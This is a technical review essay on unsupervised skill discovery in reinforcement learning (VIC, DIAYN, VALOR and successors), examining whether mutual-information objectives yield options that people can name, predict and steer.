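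People might count options differently from VIC. If a robot walks to its destination under option 2 and crawls there under option 3, anyone watching would call these different behaviours, but VIC treats them as duplicates because they end in the same place.

The training loop is the usual one, except that the reward, log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀), arrives only when the option ends. Gregor and colleagues call the discriminator the option inference function. They also train p(z|s₀), so the agent more often draws codes that earned a high reward. That step is optional, and Eysenbach and colleagues later dropped it because a learned distribution tends to collapse onto a few options.

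Because the inference function takes the starting state as an input, a code can mean different things in different places. In a corridor, code 1 could take the agent to the west end from some cells and to the east end from others, with code 2 always leading to the opposite end. The code could still be inferred from the start and end states, so the objective would be at its maximum, but a person would have to memorise where each code leads from each cell.

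### Thirty options on a grid

In the first experiment, the agent can move in four directions on a grid or stay put. After each step, the environment pushes it in a random direction with probability 0.2. The agent has 30 equally likely options, and each stops with probability 0.05 per step, so a run lasts about 20 steps on average. The inference function uses only the final cell, which encourages each option to lead to the same area wherever the agent starts.

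Gregor and colleagues show the result as 30 small maps of the grid, one per option. A cell's brightness is the probability that the inference function gives to that option when a run ends there. The bright patches lie in different parts of the grid, and the researchers conclude that the options navigate to "different, localized places". A cell can be bright on an option's map even if the option rarely ends there, as long as the other options end there even less often. But if an option reliably reaches its destination, the bright patch should include that destination.

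Most people could probably name these options from the maps and use them to predict and steer the agent. But much of this ease comes from the grid, where every option ends at a position, as it did for Kanagawa and Kaneko's ball. An agent trained to reach 30 random cells would have options that are just as easy to describe. The objective contributes by spreading the destinations out without anyone having to list them, which would help a person who wanted to send the agent to a particular place.

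### Control as the aim

The aim of Gregor and colleagues is empowerment, and they don't present the maps as evidence of interpretability. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest mutual information the agent can achieve between its choices and the resulting state. Raising e to that number gives roughly the number of different states the agent can reliably reach.

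Earlier work on empowerment treated the agent's choices as fixed sequences of actions. Kwon (2020) explains in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that one standard way of computing empowerment becomes impractical because the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Gregor and colleagues object that an agent following a fixed sequence can't react to surprises.

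"Variational Intrinsic Control" uses a "dangerous" grid to compare fixed action sequences with options that respond to the agent's current cell. The cells in the grid's open area alternate like the squares of a chessboard. On one colour only left and right moves work, and on the other only up and down moves. Any other action sends the agent to a trap in the corner, where it may stay for a long time. Permitted moves sometimes fail at random, so an agent that doesn't check its position soon loses track of which colour it is on. For fixed sequences of one to six actions, exact calculations gave low empowerment in the open area, and longer sequences lowered it further. By that measure, the agent should prefer to sit in a narrow corridor at the edge. With VIC's options, the agent learned to reach different places in the open area safely.

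Such options could help a person steer the agent, because they could choose a destination instead of checking the colour of the cell before every move. Gregor and colleagues did not test this, and they make no claim about what people would understand. When they discuss understanding, they mean the agent's understanding of its environment, and they warn that pursuing it could distract the agent from gaining control. They also describe intrinsic options as ones that "meaningfully affect the world", by which they mean that the options lead to different final states.

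### Options without numbers

The method was hard to train with neural networks, so Gregor and colleagues developed a second version with no codes at all. One policy acts, and a second network, which also receives the final observation, guesses each action the first one took. The reward for a run is

Σₜ [log q(aₜ|history, final observation) − log π(aₜ|history)],

which is high when the ending reveals which actions the agent chose along the way. Gregor and colleagues call these options implicit. They tested them in four deterministic or partly random environments and estimated the agent's empowerment in each.

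| Environment | Actions per run | Empowerment (nats) | Equivalent number of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms on a 25-by-25 grid | 25 | 6.0 | 403 |
| Three-dimensional scene, seen as small colour images | 12 | 5.4 | 221 |
| Three blocks to push on a 6-by-6 grid | 15 | 7.1 | about 1,200 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 4.6 | 99.5 |

In the block world, the agent first learned to reach different cells and later learned to move the blocks. In one run, it pushed the first block down, walked around the second to push it up, then pushed the third down. A person can easily describe that run, but there are about 1,200 possible endings, too many for anyone to learn a name for each.

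"Variational Intrinsic Control" also compares fixed sequences of actions with policies that react, on grids where the environment pushes the agent around. With 25 steps in the four-room grid, the agent with a reactive policy could reach the equivalent of 45.9 endings, compared with 4.7 for the agent using fixed sequences. In another test, agents that had first practised controlling a smaller four-room grid learned to collect a reward there faster. These results measure control and usefulness to the agent.

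Without the codes, there is no option 7 for a person to name, select or put on a button. But Gregor and colleagues point out that the second network can be seen as a policy for reaching a given final observation, so a person might steer the agent by giving it a picture of the desired result. They don't try this.

Kwon treats an implicit option as the whole trajectory and shows that the original reward leaves out a term when the environment is random. In a 15-by-15 grid with 35 small rooms, where moves had random effects, the original method failed to reach the distant rooms and a corrected version reached them all. But a trajectory includes random events and the final state as well as the agent's actions, so H(S_f|Z) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S_f), the entropy of the final state. If a coin toss put the agent in the left or right room, the mutual information would be log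 2 nats, although nobody could choose the room. A high score could therefore mislead a person who wants to steer the agent.

### When the ending is an image

In both versions, Gregor and colleagues infer options from the final observation and leave the use of the full state to future work. On a fully visible grid, this choice makes little difference. In the three-dimensional scene, the agent sees only a 40-by-40-pixel view, which depends on both its position and its heading. Turning on the spot can change nearly every pixel, while a few steps towards a distant wall may change very little.

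The researchers say the agent's runs in this scene look "intuitively much more 'consistent'" than random ones, and that the agent rotates or moves by a large amount. This is the closest the paper comes to a human judgement, and it only compares whole runs with random behaviour. The researchers don't say how the 221 endings differ from one another. The paper has no equivalent of the grid maps for this scene, because an image has no obvious place on a map.

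*IR-VIC* (2019), which adds a penalty to VIC's objective, reports that when the discriminator inferred options from partial observations, the agent learned four options that only made it face the four compass directions. Four headings score as high on the objective as four distant rooms. A person could name these options once someone pointed out the headings, but couldn't use them to send the agent anywhere.

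The experiment with handwritten digits shows that endings in images can also be easy to describe. The agent sees two digits side by side and can raise or lower either one, with 9 wrapping around to 0. After each change, the environment picks a random handwritten example of the new digit. There are 60,000 × 60,000 possible images but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent reached the equivalent of 99.5 endings without ever being told which digit an image showed.

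The agent can't control the handwriting, so the handwriting carries no information about its choices, and the objective leads it to tell images apart by digit. The same reasoning explains why two randomly moving distractors on the four-room grid did not reduce empowerment. Ignoring what the agent can't control helps interpretability when people have words for what it can control. The researchers arranged that here by making the actions change digits. A robot that controls its own joints may be able to reach thousands of distinguishable final poses that nobody has a name for.

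### Decision states

Knowing an option's destination also gives little information about what the agent does on the way. Modhe, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Decision States Through Intrinsic Control*, try to make the route clearer by finding decision states, the places where the agent's action depends on which option it is following. A crossroads is a decision state because the way to turn depends on the destination, whereas in a corridor the agent walks straight on under every option. The researchers' intuition is that locating decision states would lead to "more interpretable behavior" by showing what the options correspond to.

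They add a penalty to VIC's objective for letting the option influence the action. At each step t, the policy first computes an internal signal uₜ from the state and the code, and then chooses its action from the state and uₜ. Training maximises

I(Z;S_f|s₀) − β Σₜ I(Z;Uₜ|sₜ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The action can't carry more information about the code than the signal does, so limiting the signal also limits I(A;Z|s). Suppose the agent goes left at a crossroads under code 1 and right under code 2, with both codes equally likely there. The signal must then carry at least 0.693 nats. In the corridor before the crossroads it can carry none, and any difference between the options there would add to the penalty without making the ending easier to identify. The agent therefore does best by using its code only where the code affects the destination.

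DIAYN's objective penalises options for acting differently from one another in the same state, whereas Kanagawa and Kaneko gave their options a bonus for doing so. In both cases, the researchers hoped for meaningful options.

Modhe and colleagues tested the idea in two small worlds, using eight-step episodes. They trained for about 8,000 episodes without the penalty and then increased it gradually over another 8,000, because applying it from the start gave poor results. The first world was an empty 5-by-5 grid in which the agent started at the centre and had two options. One ended in the left half and the other in the right, and the decision states lay along the vertical line between them.

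That line makes sense once one knows where the options lead, but nothing in an empty room marks it as a place to decide. Options that divided the room into top and bottom halves would have done equally well, and the decision states would then presumably have formed a horizontal line. The map therefore shows how this agent happened to divide the room. That may help someone trying to follow the agent, but it isn't evidence that the method finds structure people would see in the environment.

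The second world was a room at the end of a corridor. The agent started at the entrance and had 32 options, more than the number of cells it could occupy, because fewer options gave poor results. Decision states appeared near the mouth of the corridor and along a line between the top and bottom halves of the room. A person would naturally expect a choice at the mouth. But every run also began at the entrance, so the options had to start diverging nearby to reach different cells in eight steps.

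Clear maps required a fixed start. When the agent started in random cells, the maps became smooth and the researchers found them hard to interpret. This is probably because an agent starting in the right half must cross the room under one option and stay in that half under the other, so the code matters almost everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed start limits the usefulness of the options, since the agent never practises choosing one anywhere else. An operator would need to choose options wherever the robot was.

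*IR-VIC* extends the method to larger mazes and describes their decision states, such as the ends of hallways and crossings, as "human-interpretable". These states are more convincingly interpretable than a line through an empty room, because a person could point to them on a floor plan without seeing the agent move. The conference version (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) instead calls them sub-goals in its abstract and emphasises their value for exploration.

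The workshop paper and the 2019 version both base their case for interpretability on the researchers' own reading of heatmaps. The researchers did not ask other people to mark where they expected a choice, or to predict the agent's route with and without the map. Such a test would be worth running. If the argument is right, people should be able to predict the next move away from decision states without knowing which option is active, but should need the option's number at decision states. They would still have to learn where each option goes, because the maps average over all the options and show only where their routes separate.

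## DIAYN: distinguishable states and the authors' own caution

VIC treats walking and crawling to the same spot as one option. DIAYN's discriminator receives every state along the way, so the two gaits can count as different options. DIAYN includes pictures of behaviours that most people would recognise at once, such as backflips, but warns in its introduction that options can be distinguishable without differing meaningfully.

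### The objective

Eysenbach and colleagues maximise

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

I(S;Z) is high when the state reveals the code. H(A|S) is high when the agent's actions in each state, taken over all the options together, are random. I(A;Z|S) is what the action reveals about the code to someone who already knows the state, and subtracting it discourages options that differ only in their actions. Writing out both mutual informations gives

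[H(Z) − H(Z|S)] + H(A|S) − [H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z)]

= H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

H(A|S) cancels, so the agent never has to measure how much its actions reveal about the code. It has to keep the code recoverable from the state while acting as randomly as it can under each code. Suppose two codes are equally likely in some state, and the agent always goes left under code 1 and right under code 2. H(A|S) and I(A;Z|S) are then both 0.693 nats, so together they add nothing to the objective. If the agent instead picks left or right with equal probability under both codes, H(A|S) is still 0.693 but I(A;Z|S) is zero, so the objective gains 0.693 nats.

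DIAYN discourages informative actions because the onlooker in the gripped cup example can't see an action that changes nothing. However, this onlooker has access to the whole state, which for Ant is 111 numbers. Leaving out actions therefore deals with the invisible torques discussed earlier, but not with tiny differences in posture, such as a knee bent two degrees further.

### The training loop

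Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent draws a code z, with all K codes equally likely, and starts an episode.
2. At each time step, the policy picks an action from the state and the code, and the environment returns the next state s′.
3. The discriminator outputs q(z|s′), and the agent receives the reward log q(z|s′) − log p(z).
4. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a built-in bonus for random actions, updates the policy. The bonus has a weight of 0.1 and takes care of H(A|S,Z).
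5. The discriminator trains on the same state and code.

With a uniform prior, −log p(z) is the constant log K. It doesn't affect which options are easiest to tell apart, but it does encourage longer episodes. Without it, the reward would never be above zero, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. With 50 codes, each step where the discriminator identifies the code with certainty earns log 50 ≈ 3.91. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent that stays up for 1,000 steps can collect about 3,900. Some of Hopper's balancing and hopping may therefore come from the rule that ends the episode rather than from the objective's preference for recognisable behaviour. Under some codes, though, the robot still falls at once despite this incentive.

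### Why the code probabilities stay fixed

VIC can also learn p(z), the probability of drawing each code. For a given set of options, the best choice is

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)),

where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z|s) while the agent follows code z. If ℓ is −0.1 for one option and −1.1 for another, the agent draws the more recognisable option 2.7 times as often. That option then gets more practice and becomes easier still to recognise, while the other hardly improves. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, a sociologist's term for advantages that accumulate.

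"Diversity Is All You Need" compares a fixed p(z) with a learned one on HalfCheetah and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. DIAYN with a learned p(z) serves as the stand-in for VIC. The effective number of options is exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when the agent draws 50 codes equally often. Learning p(z) cut this number roughly tenfold, to a handful.

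This is a good reason to fix the prior, but it doesn't show that DIAYN learned 50 different behaviours. With a uniform prior over 50 codes, exp(H(Z)) is 50 by definition, even if the robot does the same thing under every code. Strouse and colleagues' measure, which is based on the average reward, would detect such duplicates.

### Backflips, dives and curved walks

Eysenbach and colleagues describe a range of behaviours on three simulated robots. They also scored every option on each robot's standard task, running forward, although they had not used that task's reward in training.

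| Robot | Behaviours named by the researchers | Reward on the standard task |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flips, falling over | About −100 for running in place, flopping on its nose and backflips; far higher for running forwards, far lower for running backwards |
| Hopper | Balancing, hopping forwards and backwards, diving | At least 1,000 for hopping or standing all episode; 100 to 1,000 for aggressive hops and backward dives; under 100 for falling at once |
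| Ant | Jumping, walking in curves, flipping onto its back, rotating in place | None above 1,000, about what the robot gets for doing nothing |

The evidence for the names consists of selected frames and online videos. Many of the names are convincing, since few people would call a backflip anything else. But the researchers picked the frames and wrote the captions, and they don't report what share of the options had a description that clear. Nobody else named the options or tried to predict what the robot would do from an unfamiliar position.

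The simpler tasks suggest why that share matters. Many of the pole-balancing options differ in where the cart stands and how fast and far it sways. These differences are easy to see on a plot of position against time, but most viewers would probably describe all of these options as "balances the pole".

Viewers would also need long enough clips. In another test, the agent started in a hallway that led to a large room. DIAYN learned options that all went down the hallway and separated only in the room, because the reward there made up for the low reward in the hallway. A clip of the hallway alone would look much the same for every option.

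The task rewards cover all the options, so selection isn't a problem there, but an option's reward doesn't identify its behaviour. Running in place, flopping on the nose and doing backflips all score about −100. Eysenbach and colleagues reasonably read the wide range of rewards as a sign of diversity. They also state that the random seed makes no noticeable difference to the options, but their evidence about the options themselves is again based on rewards, whose spread developed similarly over five seeds in the two simpler tasks.

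### Reward, hierarchy and imitation

Three more experiments test whether the options are useful. In the first, the researchers took the option with the highest task reward on each robot and trained it further on that task. It learned faster than a policy trained from scratch, not counting the training that produced the options.

They then trained a gating policy to choose among the options. HalfCheetah had to clear hurdles, with a new choice every 10 steps, and Ant had to visit five waypoints in order, with a new choice every 100. DIAYN did better on both tasks than three algorithms without options. The gating policy learned by trial and error what each option does in each situation, so it didn't need the options to have names. A person could in principle learn the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how long that would take.

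The imitation experiment comes closest to steerability. Given the states s₁, …, s_T of a demonstration, the program picks the code most likely to have produced them:

ẑ = argmax over z of q(z|s₁) × … × q(z|s_T).

Someone who could show the robot what they wanted would then not need to know what any option was called. HalfCheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand, presumably because no option came close to one. The researchers judged these results by eye.

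"Diversity Is All You Need" also reports results for 600 imitations on the simpler tasks. A set of 50 options matched the demonstrations more closely than a set of five, and the discriminator's confidence predicted how close the match would be, so a user could spot a likely poor match before the robot moved. But the demonstrations came from DIAYN trained with a different seed, so they were the kind of behaviour the method tends to produce, which a person's requests might not be.

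Park and colleagues ran a similar test with goals, using a DIAYN variant with continuous codes whose discriminator received only the agent's position. The agent, a simulated point, reached every goal in an area about the size of the one it had trained in. In an area eight times as wide, it reached 15% of the goals, while their own method, LSD, reached 92%.

### The warning and the remedy

Eysenbach and colleagues warn that even a small difference between the states two options visit is enough to distinguish the options, which may not differ "in a semantically meaningful way". *SCALAR* (2026) also warns, citing the DIAYN paper, that training can stall once a classifier separates the options perfectly, leaving behaviours that "differ only in subtle, non-salient ways".

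DIAYN addresses this with an entropy term. If the agent acts randomly under each code, two options that are nearly alike will often visit each other's states and the discriminator will confuse them, so the options have to occupy states that are further apart.

This does set a minimum size for the differences. Suppose a robot holds its knee at one angle under code 1 and at another under code 2, and random actions make each angle vary with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A difference of 5 degrees is enough for nearly perfect recognition. If the standard deviation rises to 4 degrees, the difference has to be 20 degrees, which a viewer could probably see.

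But once the angles are that far apart, walking in two different directions instead would make the robot's options almost no easier to recognise. The entropy term makes differences larger without favouring the kinds people have words for. In the gridworld example, it did favour the options that were easier to describe, but only slightly at the weight used in practice.

Randomness can also make options harder for people to interpret. In an experiment with a point moving around a box, Eysenbach and colleagues varied the weight of the entropy term. With a small weight, the options travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unexplored. A larger weight spread them over more of the box, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart. The middle weight may be best for exploration, but the small one may be better for a person, because an option that goes to the top left is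 easier to name and predict than one that wanders around a region.

Results from Park and colleagues are more direct evidence against the remedy. In their Ant experiments, the DIAYN agents that learned only postures also had the entropy bonus. On both HalfCheetah and Ant, DIAYN agents ended closer to their starting state, on average, than a random policy did. Park and colleagues explain that a static robot is more predictable, which makes the code easier to recover.

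Park and colleagues also trained eight discrete options on HalfCheetah and tested them on a hurdle task like the one in the DIAYN paper. A gating policy did worse with options trained for 2 million episodes than with options trained for 500,000, so the options became less useful as training on the objective went on. This may help explain why the two papers give such different impressions of DIAYN. The original paper's training curves cover at most a million time steps, whereas 2 million of Park and colleagues' episodes can amount to 400 million. Some of the lively behaviours pictured in the original paper might have faded with longer training, though the two set-ups differ in other ways too.

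The entropy term therefore only partly addresses the warning. It rules out differences that are small compared with the randomness of the agent's movements, but it doesn't make the remaining differences meaningful. It also hasn't reliably kept robots from settling into poses.

### Choosing the discriminator's input

Eysenbach and colleagues also describe a way to use human knowledge, which is to give the discriminator some function of the state, f(s), instead of the full state. The agent then maximises the average of log q(z|f(s)). For the waypoint task, f(s) was Ant's centre of mass. The discriminator then can't distinguish two postures in the same place, so the robot has to travel to earn a reward. This version did better on the waypoints than ordinary DIAYN, which fits the large improvement that Smith and colleagues later found when they restricted DIAYN's discriminator to Ant's horizontal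 position.

Discarding part of the state can never increase the information that remains about the code:

I(f(S);Z) ≤ I(S;Z).

So the improvement came from a person's decision that position matters and joint angles don't, not from a richer signal. That person also knows before training that a good description of each option will say where the robot goes. Training determines only which code sends the robot where. In this variant, much of the options' meaning comes from f, and maximizing mutual information spreads the codes over the possibilities that f leaves open.

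Park and colleagues object that someone has to choose the features by hand, and that a discriminator restricted to position neglects all behaviour except movement. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, add that the method can focus learning on position but not on particular positions. For example, it can't limit the agent to learning routes to the right-hand side of a maze.

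### Options that stay in the first room

Campos and colleagues tested how much of an environment such options cover. They used ten codes, in mazes where the state is the agent's position. They described one of their baselines as DIAYN without its entropy term, although training included a small bonus for random actions.

In a maze with narrow passages, most of the baseline's options took the agent to different parts of the room where it started. An untrained agent moving at random visited about the same area. Training had sorted what the agent already did by chance into ten recognisable groups. A person could name these options by their destinations, but couldn't use them to send the agent into another room.

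The options also depended on where the agent started. In the same corridor, an agent that started in the centre learned completely different options from one that started near the left end. Someone who had learned what the codes meant in one case would have to learn them again in the other.

When Campos and colleagues plotted the trained discriminator's output, they found that it had divided the whole maze into regions, including places the agent had never visited. Once the agent was inside the region for its code, it already had the maximum reward and so had no reason to go further. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that the agent gets no reward in a new state because the discriminator can only guess there.

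Their own method, EDL, first collects states from all over the maze, then sorts them into K groups, and finally trains the policy to reach the group assigned to its code. The resulting options covered the mazes, and when the researchers collected states only from the right-hand side of a maze, the options went there. EDL maximises the same mutual information as the baselines, so the better coverage came from the choice of states. But in the maze with narrow passages, exploration failed, so the researchers had to supply the states themselves.

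Strouse and colleagues found the same problem in a four-room grid where the agent could reach 103 cells. The basic agent learned fewer than 30 distinguishable options and barely left the first room. They then trained several discriminators and rewarded the agent for visiting states on which the discriminators disagreed, because disagreement is a sign of too little data. With this reward, the best runs reached about 90 options. The basic agent had no entropy bonus, and its discriminator received only the final state, so the failure applies to DIAYN only by analogy.

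*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DIAYN in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks. DIAYN covered few states when its observations were colour images, and the researchers advise against using it for exploration in that setting. They suspect that the discriminator had trouble telling the images apart.

Better training would not remove every such limit. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analysed the exact DIAYN objective, including action entropy, in a five-state environment that can work in one of two ways. One action at the start reveals which. They proved that under every optimal set of options, the agent takes that action in at most half of its runs. They did not study human understanding, but their result shows that even an optimal set of options can neglect an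 action that a person would consider important.

Rho and colleagues suggest thinking of mutual information mainly as an "association mechanism", which assigns different behaviours to different codes but doesn't make the behaviours meaningful. They note that in simple agents, DIAYN may still produce recognisable options such as different directions of movement. That fits the DIAYN pictures. HalfCheetah can move only in a vertical plane, so many of its most distinct behaviours already have names, such as running forwards, running backwards and flipping over. Ant can behave in far more ways, and its options are correspondingly less clear. It walked in curves, and in later experiments it often just held a pose.

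## VALOR: asking whether people can tell the behaviours apart

Achiam and colleagues published VALOR in July 2018, five months after DIAYN. They took up the DIAYN paper's warning in their experiments by asking whether the learned behaviours are "recognizably distinct to a human". They watched the behaviours and judged this themselves, and they also measured how the robots moved.

### Reading changes over a whole run

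VALOR stands for Variational Autoencoding Learning of Options by Reinforcement. As in an autoencoder, one part encodes and another decodes: the policy and the environment turn a code z into a trajectory τ, and the discriminator tries to turn the trajectory back into the code. Training maximises

E[log q(z|τ)] + β H(π|z),

where H(π|z) is the randomness of the agent's actions under each code, added up over the run, and β is 0.001. VIC and DIAYN fit the same template, with log q(z|s_T) for VIC and the sum of log q(z|s_t) over all the states for DIAYN. Neither takes account of the order of events. Achiam and colleagues wanted to encourage options like "move in a circle" instead of "go to X", so their discriminator reads the trajectory as a sequence.

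VALOR's discriminator, like DIAYN's, never receives the agent's actions, so the agent can't signal its code through motor commands that change nothing in the world. The discriminator is given only 11 equally spaced observations from each run, partly to save computation and partly because the researchers cared more about slow movements than fast jitter. It works from the ten differences between successive observations. A robot that stands still produces differences of zero whatever its pose, so the agent should gain nothing from holding a different pose under each code.

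Božić and colleagues later saw the failure this rule is meant to prevent when they reran DIAYN with 50 codes on HalfCheetah. They found no option they considered meaningful. The robot held a fixed pose for the whole episode, in some cases lying on its back, even though training appeared successful from the discriminator's loss.

VALOR's rule only partly prevents this. Training runs for the walking robots last 250 steps, so the 11 observations are 25 steps apart. Suppose a robot starts upright, drops onto its left side under code 1 and its right side under code 2, and then lies still. The difference between the first two observations reveals the code, even though the other nine differences are zero. The discriminator can also miss movements that people would notice. If a leg swings exactly once every 25 steps, it is in the same position in every observation.

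### Adding codes as training goes on

All three methods trained poorly when they had to learn many codes from the start. Achiam and colleagues therefore began with a few codes and added more whenever the discriminator gave the correct code a high enough probability, about 0.86 on a logarithmic average. The number of codes K then became

min(int(1.5K + 1), K_max),

where int drops any fraction. Starting from two codes with a maximum of 64, K would go through 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40 and 61 before reaching 64. An agent that has just passed the test with K codes has an effective number of 0.86K options, by the measure that Strouse and colleagues later used. For 64 codes, that is about 55.

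This curriculum generally made training faster and more stable, with less variation between random seeds. It didn't make the behaviours much more diverse or do so consistently. The researchers' subjective impression from the robots' paths was that the curriculum made movement more erratic. Faster progress on the discriminator's test therefore had no visible benefit for a person watching, and the options may have become harder to follow.

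### Comparing VALOR, VIC and DIAYN

Achiam and colleagues trained all three methods with 64 codes, with and without the curriculum, on a moving point and three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant and a snake-like Swimmer. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout and kept the code probabilities fixed. Eysenbach and colleagues had seen VIC collapse onto a few options when it learned these probabilities, and fixing them prevented this.

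The behaviours were scored on simple measures: HalfCheetah's final position along its track, the final distance of Swimmer and Ant from the starting point, and the number of full circles Ant walked. Each chart shows 192 behaviours from three random seeds, sorted by score, and each bar is the average of five runs under one code. The scored runs lasted 1,000 steps, four times as long as the training runs, because longer runs made the differences between behaviours clearer.

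VALOR, VIC and DIAYN produced similar results. HalfCheetah and Ant learned to travel at various speeds and in various directions, but few Swimmer behaviours went more than three units from the start. DIAYN was more likely than the other two to learn to reach a fixed state and stay there. Its robots also moved less than in the original DIAYN paper, which Achiam and colleagues attribute to the different learning algorithm.

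These scores are a poor measure of whether a person could tell the options apart. If Ant walks ten units north under one code and ten units south under another, the options get the same distance score, although anyone could tell them apart. If it walks 10.0 units north under one code and 10.5 under another, the scores differ, but most viewers would call the options the same. Achiam and colleagues also plotted the paths of Ant and the moving point from above, which shows direction. For most codes, the five paths nearly coincide. This is some evidence that the options are predictable from the usual starting position, at least for someone who has already seen the path for that code.

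Achiam and colleagues describe evaluation as partly subjective, warn that their results aren't definitive and call for better measures. But they didn't recruit viewers or estimate how many of the 64 options a person could tell apart. They could have tested this directly by showing people short clips and asking them to pick the odd one out.

The VALOR paper attempted a useful control by replacing the discriminator's reward with a random one. Each code was given a random direction v in the state space, and the agent was rewarded with v · s, which is larger the further the state s lies in that direction. The paper suggested that such rewards might match human expectations about simple locomotion. HalfCheetah learned little more than one forward and one backward run per seed, Swimmer hardly moved, and Ant's behaviour varied greatly between runs of the same code. The discriminator's reward clearly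 produced more varied and repeatable behaviour than the random rewards did. However, training with a single random reward went no better, so the comparison may mainly show that these rewards are hard to learn from.

Two further experiments bear on steerability, though in neither did a person try to steer the robot. The policy receives each code as a learned list of 32 numbers, so the researchers could blend two codes by mixing their lists. Some blends gave reasonably smooth intermediate paths, which might let a person adjust a behaviour gradually instead of switching between fixed options. The researchers also trained an upper-level policy to reach a goal in a maze using one particularly good set of Ant options. This policy did about as well as a two-level agent trained from scratch, and much better than one with a random network at the lower level.

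### Later measures of diversity

Three years later, a comparison that included VALOR and DIAYN still relied on paths and information measures. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, Kim, Park and Kim (2021) used codes made of two continuous numbers and coloured each Ant path by its code. With their own method, paths with neighbouring colours mostly went in neighbouring directions. They describe this mapping as simpler and more predictable, and a person could probably learn it faster than a jumbled one. They left out a measure of interpretability that compares learned factors with known ones, citing Locatello and colleagues' work to argue that unsupervised methods can't be expected to score well on it. They claim their options are more interpretable, but they didn't test this on people or with a formal measure.

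Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, offers a way to count options that could include human judgement. The user chooses a function that gives every pair of options a similarity, with 1 for identical options. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of options n, the effective number of different options is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

With a similarity function based on how much the options' paths overlap, eight random options scored 2.6 and eight options trained with mutual information scored 7.6. Lintunen used only mathematical similarity functions, but viewers' similarity ratings could be used instead. If viewers saw the eight trained options as four pairs of identical behaviours, the score would be 4. The gap between 7.6 and 4 would show how much of the diversity people could not see.

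### The hand and the toddler

Achiam and colleagues also tried two more complex bodies. The first was a simulated hand, with 48 numbers describing its state and 20 controls. With the curriculum, every agent mastered 64 codes within 2,000 training iterations. The results usually included some natural gestures, such as pointing, bringing the thumb and forefinger together, and "one common rude gesture". They also included splayed positions that would hurt a real hand. People could probably name the natural gestures, because they already use them to communicate. The researchers don't report what share of the 64 looked natural.

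The second body was a humanoid called the toddler, with 335 numbers for its state and 35 controls. The toddler often struggled to learn more than a handful of behaviours. In the training run the researchers show, it had reached only 40 codes after 15,000 iterations. They call its behaviours "extremely unnatural", and it learned no natural crawling or walking. Yet the curriculum can reach 40 codes only from 26, so the discriminator must have passed its test with 26 codes, which corresponds to an effective number of about 22 options.

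Achiam and colleagues explain this by arguing that natural behaviours form a set of measure zero among all possible behaviours of a complex body, much as a line takes up none of the area of a square. The objective doesn't favour natural behaviours, so training is unlikely to find them.

Natural poses quickly become rare as the number of controls grows. For a rough estimate, suppose a pose counts as natural only if every control is within a particular third of its range. A random setting of the toddler's 35 controls would qualify with probability (1/3)³⁵, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. For the hand's 20 controls, the probability is about 3 in 10¹⁰. The hand learned natural gestures even though this probability is also negligible, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Difficulty probably matters too, because a toddler may fall over if it moves one leg wrongly, while a hand can point without having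 to balance.

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, later tested METRA, which rewards distance in time, on a humanoid whose state consisted of 358 numbers. In every run, and with every setting they tried, the humanoid learned to fall down and lie still in different positions, although training had optimised the diversity objective well. When they gave METRA's encoder only the velocity of the pelvis, the humanoid moved around in different directions. So METRA could learn to travel with this body, but its objective did not favour travelling over lying down when the encoder received the full state.

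They also added a term to METRA that draws the agent towards recorded human movement, and its success rate at reaching target poses rose from zero to 24%. The results of both changes support Achiam and colleagues' view that the objective itself doesn't favour the behaviours people have in mind.

### Unnatural behaviour can still be interpretable

A behaviour that no human would perform may still be easy to describe, as when HalfCheetah lies on its back. Božić and colleagues call such options meaningless, but they use "meaningful" for options that resemble the best policy for the robot's usual task, possibly with some variation. That is a standard of usefulness, and an option can fail it even if everyone who sees it gives it the same name.

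Tirinzoni and colleagues compared their own method, which learns partly from recorded human movement, with TD3 agents trained separately on each task. Fifty people watched pairs of videos for 45 tasks described in words, such as standing with one hand low and the other high. They judged whether each humanoid had done the task and which one moved more like a human. The two methods had similar success rates, but the raters found Tirinzoni and colleagues' method more natural in 83% of cases and TD3 in only 4%. The raters could often recognise what a humanoid was doing even when it moved strangely.

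The raters were given the task description, which made their job easier than naming a behaviour from scratch. The TD3 agents had also trained on tasks that people had defined, whereas an option can be a behaviour that nobody had in mind. The study therefore shows that unnatural movement doesn't prevent recognition, but it doesn't show that people could name the toddler's options. Achiam and colleagues don't describe those options individually.

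Natural movement would probably help people predict what an option will do next, because they know what usually follows the first step of a walk. Natural movement alone would not let people name the options, since 40 slightly different walks would be as hard to tell apart as 40 slightly different ways of lying on the floor.

### Hundreds of codes

With the moving point, Achiam and colleagues raised the maximum to 1,024 codes, and the agent learned hundreds of behaviours that the discriminator could tell apart. They warn that training may have divided the agent's existing behaviours into finer and finer groups without widening their range.

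For example, suppose the point moves in a straight line from its start, in a different direction for each code. With eight codes the directions are 45 degrees apart, and with 512 they are 0.7 degrees apart. If the heading varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a good discriminator still identifies the right code more than 99.9% of the time. The mutual information triples, from log 8 = 2.08 nats to log 512 = 6.24. But the point still moves outwards in a straight line, and a viewer who can judge direction to within about 20 degrees can distinguish no more options than with eight codes.

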